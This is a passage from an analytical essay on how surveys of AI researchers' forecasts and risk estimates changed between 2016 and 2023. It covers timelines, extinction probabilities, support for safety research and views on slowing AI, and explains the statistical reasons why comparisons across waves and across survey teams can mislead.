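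The most serious alternative explanation is a change in who replied, because in 2023 the organisers paid respondents and far fewer people dropped out. To produce a shift of seven years, the gap between the forecasts of respondents and nonrespondents would have to change by about eight years (7 ÷ 0.85). That is possible, but some evidence counts against it. If the 2023 sample had contained many more people with high expectations of AI in general, answers to other questions should have changed too. Yet in both waves the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. The share who said that progress in their own area had sped up during their career rose only from 56% to 60%. This is a weak check because medians tend to stay at round numbers, but it suggests that timelines changed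 rather than that the sample became more enthusiastic.

The shift is therefore real. Researchers who publish at these venues expected HLMI about a decade sooner than their counterparts had fourteen months earlier. Thirteen years is a reasonable estimate of the shift, but it could easily be nine or sixteen.

The size of the shift also depends on which row of the first table someone reads. The 10% date for HLMI moved two years, while the 50% date for FAOL moved 48. The proportional changes are more consistent, so saying that researchers cut their timelines by a third or more describes the whole change better than saying the date moved thirteen years. Measured from 2023, the time until a 50% chance fell by about a third for both HLMI and FAOL. The time until a 10% chance of HLMI also fell by about a third, from 6 years using the 2022 survey's date to 4 using the 2023 survey's. The time until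 a 10% chance of FAOL fell by nearly half.

### Between 2016 and 2022, not much that anyone can be sure of

The earlier period can't be summarized that way, because the 50% date for HLMI hardly moved, its 10% date moved later by four years, and both dates for FAOL moved later by more than a decade.

Some of this would have happened without any change in outlook, because a sensible forecaster moves their dates later as years pass without the event. Fitting a gamma distribution to the two dates published for each event in 2016 gives an estimate of this effect. For HLMI, the fitted distribution gives about a 6% chance of arrival before the 2022 survey. The next table shows what each date would have become if the field had behaved like a single forecaster who learned only that the event hadn't happened yet.

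| Forecast | 2016 wave | Expected in 2022 from the passage of time alone | 2022 wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | About 2029 | 2029 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | About 2065 | 2060 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | About 2041 | 2050 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | About 2143 | 2164 |

The passage of time accounts for the four-year delay in the 10% date for HLMI, so the delay isn't evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic. The 50% date was about five years earlier than expected, which suggests that researchers had slightly revised their forecasts towards HLMI arriving sooner. For FAOL, both dates were later than the passage of time alone can explain.

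These differences may not mean much, because the samples were small. Scaling the standard errors from Yuen's test to the number of people who answered in 2016 and 2022 gives a rough margin of error of five years either way for the change in the HLMI date and nearly thirty for the change in the FAOL date. The 26-year delay in the 50% date for FAOL and the one-year change for HLMI are both within their margins. The HLMI result is consistent with a true shift of several years in either direction.

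Judging by the answers to another question, enthusiasm may have cooled a little. In 2016, 67% of respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and 10% said it had been faster in the first half. By 2022 the figures were 56% and 18%. This change fits the later dates for FAOL better than it fits steadily shrinking timelines, though the answers aren't forecasts and the respondents were mostly different people.

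The flat HLMI date between 2016 and 2022 is therefore weak evidence that opinion was stable. It rules out a large shift, unless other changes happened to cancel it, but not a modest one.

Between 2016 and 2023, the 50% date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, from 2061 to 2047. Over the same period, the 10% date moved two years later, and researchers came to expect that truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople would keep their jobs for longer. People who cover the whole series often want to summarize it in one sentence, usually that timelines have shortened, but that leaves out the results that moved later. Almost all of the movement towards earlier dates took place between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and for FAOL it more than reversed an earlier shift towards later dates. A straight line from 2061 to 2047 would suggest that the HLMI date moved two years earlier each year, which happened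 neither between 2016 and 2022 nor between 2022 and 2023.

### The 2024 wave

The 2023 wave followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI. A single survey taken then can't show whether researchers had changed their views permanently or were reacting to an unusual year. Another wave soon afterwards would help to settle this, and AI Impacts ran one in 2024.

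As of early December 2026, no results from the 2024 wave appear to be public, so nobody can yet run the same checks on it. In July 2025 Grace replied to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results "should be out soon". In January 2026 the newest post on AI Impacts' blog was still her FAQ from the previous October.

If the 2024 sample is about as large as the 2023 sample, the survey should be able to detect a change of two or three years in the HLMI date, a much smaller change than the 2022 survey could detect. A return to the late 2050s would suggest that the 2023 result was partly a reaction to the news, while a date in the mid-2040s or earlier would suggest a lasting revision. Either conclusion would require calculating the 2023 and 2024 forecasts with the same code and comparing results only within the same question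 format.

Newer surveys can't simply replace the 2023 one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. Someone can hold that view whether they expect HLMI in five years or fifty, so the finding doesn't show whether the expected date has changed since 2023.

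## Have researchers' views of the risk from AI changed?

AI researchers seemed to become less afraid of HLMI between 2022 and 2023, even though they expected it sooner. ESPAI asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean probability for that outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both waves.

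So someone could use the same answers to report that concern hadn't changed, had fallen by a fifth, or had fallen by a third. The next table adds the 2016 wave and the other four outcomes. The 2023 means come from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and those for the two earlier waves come from AI Impacts.

| Long-run impact of HLMI | Median 2016 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 | Mean 2016 | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 |
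|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 10% | 27% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 15% | 20% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 15% | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% | 9% | 14% | 9% |

The mean for "extremely bad" was 9% in both 2016 and 2023, so the 2022 wave is the outlier. A comparison of only 2016 and 2023 would show no change in either the mean or the median.

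### Why the median stays at 5%

Answers about risk cluster at round numbers such as 0%, 5% and 10%, as forecasts do, and the median is the value of whichever cluster contains the middle respondent.

Suppose ten people answer 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 60%. The mean is 12%, the median is 5%, and four of the ten give at least 10%. If one of the 10% answers changes to 5% and the 60% answer changes to 25%, the mean falls to 8% and only three people give at least 10%, but the median stays at 5%.

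In the 2023 wave, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. Answers from 5% up to but not including 10% therefore ran from about the 42nd percentile to the 62nd, and the median of 5% was well inside that range. The median was also 5% in 2022, but that year the range ended at the 52nd percentile. If another 3% of respondents had answered 10% instead of 5% in 2022, the median would have been 10%, and it would have appeared to halve in 2023.

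The median for "extremely good" jumped in this way between 2016 and 2022, halving from 20% to 10%, while the mean only fell from 27% to 24%. Grace and colleagues mention the halving as a sign that researchers had become somewhat less optimistic. They are probably right about the direction, but the median greatly exaggerates the size of the change.

A median that changes so little is also a weak test of whether two groups agree. AI Impacts points out that respondents who had barely thought about the social impacts of very advanced AI gave extinction or something similar a median probability of 5%, the same as for all respondents. That is a good answer to critics who think worried respondents produced the 5%. But it doesn't show that worried and unworried people think alike, and the median among those who had thought about the subject a lot was 9%.

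### What could explain the fall from 48% to 38%?

Chance is an unlikely explanation. The standard error of a difference between two shares is:

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

With 48% of 559 people in 2022 and 38% of 2,704 in 2023, the standard error of the difference is 2.3 percentage points. The ten-point fall is more than four times as large, and its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 15 points.

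Missing answers are a more plausible explanation for the gap between 48% and 38%, because about a quarter of the 2022 respondents skipped this question. If those who skipped it were less worried than those who answered, the 48% was too high. But to account for the whole gap, only 7% of those who skipped it could have held the view, compared with 48% of those who answered. If 30% of them held it, the missing answers would explain about four of the ten points.

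Some of those people may have skipped the question instead of leaving the survey. Grace and colleagues say it was the only question that respondents couldn't skip in 2023. If people could skip it in 2022, the least interested may have done so. But more than 90% of those who saw any given question answered it, so skipping can account for at most about five percentage points, even if nobody who skipped would have answered 10% or more.

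Payment is harder to rule out as an explanation. Respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a mean probability of 9% in 2016 and 2023, when the organisers offered a reward, and 14% in 2022, when they apparently didn't. This is what one would expect if unpaid surveys attract people who already worry about AI.

### The extinction questions didn't fall

Other questions in the same two waves provide a check on these explanations. In 2022 the organisers began asking directly for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version covered future AI advances causing this in any way, and another covered this happening because humans were unable to control future AI systems. In 2023 they added a version that covered any cause but only within 100 years. Nobody answered more than one version.

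| Version | Answers in 2022 | Mean (median) in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Mean (median) in 2023 | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 149 | 15.7% (5%) | 1,321 | 16.2% (5%) | 47% |
| Loss of control | 162 | 20.5% (10%) | 661 | 19.4% (10%) | 51% |
| Any cause, within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 655 | 14.4% (5%) | 41% |

The mean rose by half a point on the any-cause question and fell by about one point on the loss-of-control question. Both changes are well within sampling error, which is roughly four points either way, based on Grace and colleagues' standard deviations. The average of the two changes, weighted towards the more precise one, is a fall of 0.2 points, give or take about three. A fall of five points, like the one on the question about the long-run impact of HLMI, is outside that range.

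If the 2022 sample had contained too many worried people, their answers about extinction should also have been too high, and should have come down in 2023. They did not, which counts against payment and drop-out as explanations. It also counts against a real decline in worry, which should have lowered those answers too.

The cause may therefore lie in the impact question itself. Making it compulsory could have affected the answers, as could the changes to the order of the questions in 2023. Respondents may also have changed what they count as "extremely bad". Extinction is the example given, so an extremely bad outcome should be at least about as likely as extinction. The two means were close in 2022, at 14% and 15.7%, but in 2023 they were 9% and 16.2%. Perhaps some people consider disempowerment only "on balance bad", or give smaller numbers when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes.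 AI Impacts acknowledges that it isn't clear which outcomes respondents have in mind, and says that some wrote in risks other than extinction.

Nobody has tested these possibilities. Respondents' lower answers to the impact question in 2023 are poor evidence that researchers had become less worried about AI.

### How to make a trend out of two wordings

The extinction questions are similar enough that a reader could easily compare answers to one version with answers to another. Comparing the 2022 question about loss of control with the 2023 question about any cause makes the median risk of extinction appear to halve, from 10% to 5%. Swapping the years makes it appear to double. Neither question shows a detectable change when its own answers from the two years are compared.

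A significance test can't show whether the answers to two surveys differ because time passed or because the wording changed. The mean estimate for loss of control in 2022 was 20.5%, and the mean for any cause within 100 years in 2023 was 14.4%. The difference of 6.1 points is about 2.7 times its standard error. Most researchers would call that significant, but it means only that the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

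Logic can't correct for the difference in wording, because respondents' answers were inconsistent. In both waves, they gave a higher probability to extinction through loss of control of AI than to AI causing extinction in any way, though the first is just one case of the second and so can't be more probable. AI Impacts called this result weird in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and suggested that it could be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or an effect of the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a story as more likely when its details fit together well.

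Noise was a plausible explanation at the time, because the gap of 4.8 points was less than twice its standard error. It is much less plausible given the larger 2023 samples, where the gap was 3.2 points, or 2.7 standard errors, in the same direction. Naming a way for things to go wrong seems to make the outcome feel more likely, so nobody could have predicted even the direction of the difference from the meaning of the questions.

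In 2023, 41% of respondents gave extinction within 100 years at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% when the question had no time limit. The lower figure is consistent with the fact that extinction within 100 years can't be more likely than extinction at any time.

### Was there a dip in 2019?

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, the 2019 survey that partly reworded the definition of HLMI, the median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. Placing this result among the ESPAI waves produces the series 5%, 2%, 5%, 5%, which makes it look as if researchers' concern dropped temporarily.

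A small difference in responses could produce that dip. The median drops below 5% as soon as fewer than half of respondents give 5% or more, and the next common answers below that are 2% and 1%. With 373 people answering, sampling error alone can move a share near one half by five percentage points in either direction. The new definition might have contributed too, because it describes a less powerful machine that outperforms the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. However, the survey's organisers found no significant difference between people who answered under the old and new definitions, and pooled their answers.

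They also combined each person's five probabilities into a single score, which uses more information than the median for one outcome. The score appears to range from −2, for certainty of an extremely bad outcome, to +2, for certainty of an extremely good one. The average was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). The 2% figure therefore probably reflects the choice of statistic and slight differences in the survey rather than a drop in concern.

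The published means allow the same calculation for the later waves. For 2023 it is:

2 × 0.23 + 0.29 − 0.18 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.39

The same formula gives 0.52 for 2016, matching the published score, and about 0.29 for 2022. A *p*-value of 0.08 for a difference of 0.07 implies a standard error of about 0.04, and the error should be no larger when comparing 2016 with the bigger 2023 sample. The fall of 0.13 between those two waves is therefore probably more than chance. Researchers in 2023 had a less positive view of HLMI than those in 2016, although it was still positive on balance. They gave the same probability to "extremely bad", less to "extremely good" and more to "on balance bad".

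### Support for safety research rose, then levelled off

The answers on how much society should prioritise AI safety research give much better evidence of change. The questionnaire defines this research as aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. The last two columns of the table compare each wave with the one before.

| Wave | Answers | Wanted it prioritised more | Change | Standard error of the change |
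|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% | | |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% | 19 points | 4.8 points |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% | 2 points | 3.1 points |

The rise between 2016 and 2022 is about four times its standard error. The rise between 2022 and 2023 is smaller than its standard error, so the true change could have been anything from a fall of four points to a rise of eight. Other published figures for the same waves differ slightly (48% for 2016 in the original paper, 69% for 2022 on AI Impacts' website), but a difference of one point doesn't change this conclusion.

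Drop-out can't easily explain the rise from 2016 to 2022 in the share of respondents who wanted more safety research. The 2022 share would fall to the 2016 level, about 49% or 50%, only if none of the 27% who left the 2022 survey early had wanted more. The lack of payment in 2022 can't easily explain the rise either, because the paid respondents of 2023 gave nearly the same answer.

Most of the change was a drop in the share of researchers who thought AI safety research should be prioritized "about the same" as it was. In AI Impacts' breakdown, that share fell from 38% in 2016 to 20% in 2022, while the share who answered "much more" rose from 14% to 33%. The share who wanted less hardly changed, going from 13% to 11%.

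The question asks how much priority safety research should get relative to what it gets now, and society was paying more attention to AI safety in 2022 than in 2016. Someone with a fixed idea of the right amount of safety research should therefore have become less likely to answer "more", so the 19-point rise may understate how far opinion moved. The flat result between 2022 and 2023 could likewise hide a further increase, since governments and the public took up the subject in the months between those surveys.

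### Stuart Russell's problem

Another set of questions tests whether researchers accept the reasoning behind some of these worries. Respondents read a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a highly capable system will pursue exactly the objective it has, even at the expense of things its designers left out, so "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". This is one description of the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system's goals match what people value.

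The share of respondents who said that the argument didn't point to a real or important problem fell from 30% in 2016 to 18% in 2022. Over the same period, the share who placed the problem among the most important in the field rose from 5% to 21%, and the share who considered it harder than other problems in AI rose from 33% to 57%. If these questions had about as many respondents as the one on safety research, these two increases are each about five times their standard error.

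The answers in between are harder to compare. The fourth option on importance is "an important problem" in Grace and colleagues' table for 2016 but "a very important problem" in the 2022 questionnaire, though the table may have shortened it. If the wording did change, adding "very" should have drawn people away from the next stronger option, so it can't explain why that option became four times as popular.

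In 2023 the share who considered the problem harder than others was again 57%, but fewer respondents chose the strongest answers. The share answering "among the most important problems in the field" fell from 21% to 13%, and the share answering "much harder" fell from 26% to 21%, while the next-strongest answer to each question gained four or five points. Respondents in 2023 may have preferred milder options in general. That would also fit their lower probabilities for an "extremely bad" outcome, but not their unchanged answers on extinction.

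Even when they agreed that the problem was important, most researchers didn't think that working on it was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. In 2016, 8% thought it was more valuable and 63% thought it was less valuable. By 2022, those figures were 27% and 40%.

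## Can surveys by different teams be joined into one series?

ESPAI's published results cover only 2016 to 2023, so anyone who wants to know what AI researchers expected before then, or what they think now, has to use surveys by other teams. Drawing a single trend line through all the results could be misleading.

In the oldest survey, from 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Baum and colleagues ran a small conference poll in 2009, and Sandberg and Bostrom ran another in 2011. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes all three polls and adds a larger survey. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked other people Müller and Bostrom's question. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people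 at three conferences in 2018 how soon AI could do given shares of all paid work.

Several of these surveys drew respondents from conferences about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad abilities instead of specialised ones. One of these conferences was HLAI, a 2018 meeting that included the yearly AGI conference.

| Survey | Who answered | Number | Event | Median date |
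|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | Computer scientists in or near machine intelligence | 67 | "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" | About 2022 |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | People at an AGI conference | 21 | AI passes a third-grade exam; passes a Turing test; does Nobel-level research | 2030; 2040; 2045 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | People at the Winter Intelligence Conference | 35 | "human-level machine intelligence" | 2050 |
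| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Two conferences, a Greek AI association and 100 highly cited authors | 170 | A machine can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Walsh, 2017 | Authors at two AI conferences; robotics experts | 200; 101 | As in the row above | 2061; 2065 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | People at ICML, IJCAI and HLAI | 164 | AI systems can together do 90% of paid human tasks; 99% of them | 2043; 2068 |

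All the dates except Michie's are for a 50% chance. The 2018 dates are the survey year plus the median waits of 25 and 50 years.

Michie asked how many years it would take. Müller and Bostrom list the answers as 1% for 10 years, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. Those add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people, not percentages. Either way, the middle answer is 50 years, or 2022. In 2022, ESPAI's respondents estimated that HLMI was still 38 years away.

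A chart of medians also leaves out any survey that didn't produce a date. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In the unpublished results, which Müller and Bostrom obtained, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". The median answer, "more than 50 years", can't be plotted as a date, and leaving the survey out probably makes researchers of the time look more optimistic than they were.

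### Most professions, or every task?

Müller and Bostrom also used the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), but their definition is easier to meet than ESPAI's. Theirs requires a machine to do the work of most professions as well as a typical human, while ESPAI's requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that matched typical humans in most professions but cost twice as much would meet only Müller and Bostrom's definition.

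So switching from the earlier survey's question to ESPAI's should push the date later even if nobody has changed their mind. The date did get later, from 2040 in the earlier survey to 2061 in ESPAI's 2016 wave.

Müller and Bostrom's definition is stricter in one respect, because it requires a single machine that can do most professions, while ESPAI's allows a different machine for each task. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about both arrangements, requiring one broadly capable system added 7.5 years to the median wait for 90% of tasks and nothing to the wait for 99%. This difference therefore probably matters less than the one between "most" and "every".

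The size of that jump depends on what "most" means, which could be anything from just over half upward. The respondents in 2018 expected AI to be able to do half of all paid tasks in 10 years, 90% in 25 and 99% in 50, so they expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%. Müller and Bostrom concede that they should have defined "most". They also didn't specify whether they meant most of the professions that exist or the professions that most people work in, which could be a much shorter list.

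But the people who gave those answers saw the percentages in ascending order, on successive pages, and anyone who did would space their dates out. Someone who sees only one definition has nothing to compare it with and may just answer as if asked when AI will be about as good as people.

There is some evidence that people do this. Walsh's AI authors put Müller and Bostrom's easier event at 2061, about seven months after ESPAI's respondents had put the harder one at 2061. ESPAI's own respondents expect HLMI decades before FAOL, when logic suggests the reverse. At other times the event matters a great deal. On the same day of the 2006 conference, 19% of voters thought machines could simulate all of human intelligence within 50 years, but 49% thought that people would by then understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. (Understanding might come before building,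 so the two answers don't have to match.)

The difference in definitions could therefore explain none, some or all of the 21-year gap between 2040 and 2061. No survey in the table randomly assigned half its respondents to each definition, so nobody has a correction for converting one date into the other.

### Four populations in one survey

Müller and Bostrom's survey is more useful for comparing its four groups of respondents than as a single point on a chart. They sent the same questions to all four within about six months, so wording and timing can't explain much of the difference between the groups' answers.

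| Group | Invited | Replied | 50% chance of HLMI | Mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| **All** | **549** | **31%** | **2040** | **18%** |

The AGI participants expected HLMI ten years earlier than the highly cited authors did. The size of that gap is uncertain because only 29 of those authors replied, so by chance their median could fall anywhere from about the tenth to the twentieth of their ranked answers. The two groups' dates for a 10% chance of HLMI were only two years apart. Still, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a difference in the same direction five years later. In their regression, HLAI attendees gave earlier dates than ICML and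 IJCAI attendees, and the conference attended had a significant effect on every forecast.

The combined date is 2040, although three of the groups answered 2048 or later, because AGI participants made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who replied, which pulled the median to their own answer. Weighting the replies to match the invitation list would count each AGI participant about half and each member of the Greek association about three times. The combined date would then be later, but 26 Greek researchers would carry nearly half of the total weight.

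AGI researchers aren't always as eager to reply as they were in 2012. In 2018, by Gruetzemacher and colleagues' counts, 38% of the people contacted at HLAI finished the survey, compared with 42% at the other two conferences. (Their paper reports completion rates of 50.6% and 37.5%, which don't match those counts.) Correcting every survey for the eagerness seen in 2012 would therefore make some results less accurate.

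The change of respondents is enough to explain the apparent fall in concern about AI in the last column of the table. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome an average of 18%, and ESPAI's respondents gave it 9% in 2016, less than four years later. But the highly cited authors among Müller and Bostrom's respondents, who resemble ESPAI's population much more closely than the AGI conference-goers do, had given it 8%. The wording also differed slightly, since Müller and Bostrom's example of an extremely bad outcome was "existential catastrophe" and ESPAI's is human extinction.

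### Walsh's update

Walsh suspected that the AGI group had made Müller and Bostrom's dates too early for the field as a whole. He also wanted to "update and enlarge upon" their survey, since the successes of deep learning might have led experts to give earlier dates. Early in 2017, he put their definition, word for word, to authors from the AAAI and IJCAI conferences and got a date of 2061.

If both surveys used the same definition, the difference between their results could mean that expert forecasts moved 21 years later, from 2040 to 2061. That would be strange after four years of strong progress in AI. The difference shrinks to 11 years, from 2050 to 2061, if the authors Walsh surveyed are compared with only the highly cited authors in the earlier survey, so about half of it depends on which earlier group is used.

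The remaining 11 years aren't reliable evidence of a change in opinion either, because Walsh changed how people answered. Müller and Bostrom's respondents could pick any year up to 5000, while Walsh's chose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never". Walsh estimated 2061 by interpolating between 2050 and 2075, which means that fewer than half of his AI authors chose 2050 or earlier and more than half chose 2075 or earlier. Their median answer was therefore 2075. The shift from Müller and Bostrom's survey is 11 years if the analyst uses Walsh's interpolated estimate, and 25 years if the analyst uses the median answer, which is what Müller and Bostrom reported.

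The surveys also differed in how they handled "never". Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages. This can't have mattered much for the 50% chance, where only seven people (4%) ticked "never", but 28 (16.5%) ticked it for the 90% chance. Counting them would move the median for 90% to about the 60th percentile of the years people gave, which is probably later than the published 2075.

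The respondents also answered different questions just before they estimated when HLMI would arrive. Walsh's respondents judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation, while Müller and Bostrom's picked from a list the research approaches that might lead to HLMI. Müller and Bostrom put their list first to get people thinking about what HLMI involves. The job ratings were the main purpose of Walsh's survey, but they could still have influenced the dates respondents gave afterwards.

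Walsh's survey does isolate the effect of expertise at one moment. Alongside the experts, 548 readers of the news site The Conversation filled in the same questionnaire. Their median date was 2039, which is 22 years earlier than the AI authors' median. Both groups rated the same jobs and chose from the same dates, so the gap must come from differences between the people. The robotics experts' median, 2065, was close to the AI authors'. The readers had followed a link in an article about an AI beating top poker players, so they don't represent the public at large.

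Finding out whether opinion had moved since 2012 would have required surveying the same kinds of people again. Müller and Bostrom had suggested repeating their questionnaire later for this purpose.

### Do more researchers now want to slow down?

The same temptation arises with newer surveys, and the conclusions matter more to policy. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, respondents said which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic. According to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*, about 35% chose a slower pace than the current one and 27% chose the current pace, which leaves about 38% for a faster one. Three times as many respondents chose "much faster" (15.6%) as "much slower", so most of those who wanted slower progress wanted it only somewhat slower.

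In the November 2026 survey that Sandle reports, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of frontier AI (the most capable systems).

A survey that a University College London team ran in the summer of 2024 comes between the two. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) believe that their sample of more than 4,000 AI researchers is the largest so far. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour.

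In order, the figures are 35%, 40% and more than 50%. This looks like a steady rise, and a chart of it would be persuasive.

Yet the three questions have different thresholds. A researcher who is happy with today's pace could easily oppose developing AI "as quickly as possible" because the phrase sounds reckless. The nearest match in ESPAI's answers would then be the share who didn't want faster development, about 62%, and the same chart would start with a fall of more than 20 points.

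The 2026 result concerns frontier AI, whereas ESPAI asked about AI progress in general. That difference alone could raise the share above ESPAI's, because someone who wants faster progress in medical imaging or robotics may still want the leading companies to slow down. Asking about policy rather than optimism could lower the share. A person might feel most optimistic about slow AI progress and still oppose any attempt to bring it about, perhaps because they expect rival countries to carry on regardless. That person would be included in ESPAI's 35% but not in the share who support a policy of slowing down.

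Judging whether opinion has moved requires the exact 2026 question, the list the organisers sampled from, and the response rate. The summary of Sandle's article includes none of these. The sample matters as much as the wording. Tech Brew notes that researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development, so the result depends partly on how many of them took part. If the response rate was close to ESPAI's 15%, the worst-case bounds would be too wide to show which side has a majority.

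This evidence doesn't establish that support for slowing down has grown since 2023, though it may well have. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). But a petition doesn't show how many people read it and disagreed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, so that the option exists, but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself.

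The way to find out is dull. Someone has to put ESPAI's question on pace to ESPAI's population again.

### What pooling is good for

The other surveys are still useful. If teams using different methods ask different people different questions and get similar answers, no single team's methods can explain the similarity.

The six medians from the 2009 to 2018 surveys, including ESPAI's 2016 wave, range from 2040 to 2061 and average 2049, using the Turing test date for Baum and colleagues, the AI authors' date for Walsh and the 90% scenario for Gruetzemacher and colleagues. The respondents include AGI enthusiasts, senior academics and machine learning authors, some answering on paper and some online. This is decent evidence that researchers in those years typically expected something like human-level AI around the middle of the century, rather than very soon or centuries later.

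The agreement is a little less impressive than it would be if the six surveys were fully independent. Many of Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents had also been at the 2009 AGI conference, and Bostrom worked on two of the six surveys. Respondents may also share a habit, since Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions about AI tend to land "in 25 years or so" whenever someone asks. If different groups agree because they all choose a comfortably distant date, their agreement reflects that habit more than knowledge of the field. However, the predicted waits in these six surveys ranged from 25 to 45 years, so the habit can't be very strict.

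A trend is much harder to extract than a level. Pollsters use the term "house effect" for the amount by which one organisation's results tend to differ from everyone else's because of how it works. The six medians have a standard deviation of about 10 years. Suppose for simplicity that all of this comes from independent house effects. Averaging six surveys then cuts the error in the level to about 4 years:

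10 / √6 ≈ 4

Subtracting one survey from another makes the error larger:

√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14

So a difference between two surveys by different teams would have a typical error of 14 years, slightly more than the 13-year shift that ESPAI found between 2022 and 2023.

Fitting a line to all six doesn't produce a reliable trend. In the best-fitting line, the expected date of human-level AI moves about 1.4 years later with every year that passed, so the expected wait grew. Replacing the 90% scenario from 2018 with the 99% scenario, which the same people answered in the same sitting, raises the shift to about 3 years per year.

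The errors are also correlated with time. The surveys from 2009 to 2013 relied heavily on people at AGI conferences, who expect human-level AI sooner, while most later respondents came from mainstream AI conferences. A line through the six medians would therefore slope towards later dates even if neither group had changed its mind, and more surveys with the same imbalance would only make the slope look better established.

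## What do surveys that return to the same people show?

A panel survey returns to the same people, which removes the composition effect among those who answer twice. If 30% of them took their first degree in Asia, that share is the same in both waves. As long as the question and the processing also stay the same, any difference in their answers comes from a change of mind or chance.

Other fields rely heavily on panels. *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging* (Wagner, Leissou and colleagues, 2026) calls them a cornerstone of research on ageing, partly because they are better than one-off surveys at establishing causes. The two main examples in AI forecasting are the 2019 follow-up of ESPAI's 2016 respondents and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025.

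### Why asking the same people is more precise

A panel can also reduce sampling error. By bad luck, any sample may contain too many sceptics. With fresh samples, the luck in one wave has nothing to do with the luck in the next, so the two errors add up. A panel with too many sceptics has them in both waves, and much of the error disappears in the subtraction:

*variance of the change = variance of the first average + variance of the second average − 2 × covariance of the two averages*

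If 200 researchers answer each wave and their dates for HLMI have a standard deviation of 30 years, each wave's average has a variance of 30² ÷ 200 = 4.5. When the two waves question different people, the covariance between the averages is zero, so the change has a variance of 4.5 + 4.5 = 9. Its standard error is 3 years, and its 95% margin of error is 5.9 years either way.

If the same 200 people instead answer both times, with a correlation of 0.5 between their two answers, the covariance is 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25. The variance of the change falls to 4.5, and the margin shrinks to 4.2 years. With fresh samples, the organisers would need 400 people in each wave to get the same margin.

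The benefit depends on how well people keep their places relative to each other. *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) ranked economists by their inflation forecasts in each round of a quarterly survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The correlation between a person's ranks was 0.48 from one quarter to the next, 0.32 after a year and 0.13 after four years. If AI researchers' relative positions change as much, a panel with four years between waves would have a margin of 5.5 years instead of 5.9. That improvement is hardly worth the trouble, though the panel would still remove the composition effect.

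### The 2016 respondents, three years later

*Forecasting AI Progress* surveyed both a panel and a fresh sample in 2019. For the panel, it contacted all 352 people who had answered ESPAI's 2016 wave, and for the fresh sample, 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML.

Panel members saw the 2016 definition of HLMI again, and the comparison covers those who answered in the same format both times. The fresh sample saw a new, easier definition, which requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks instead of every task.

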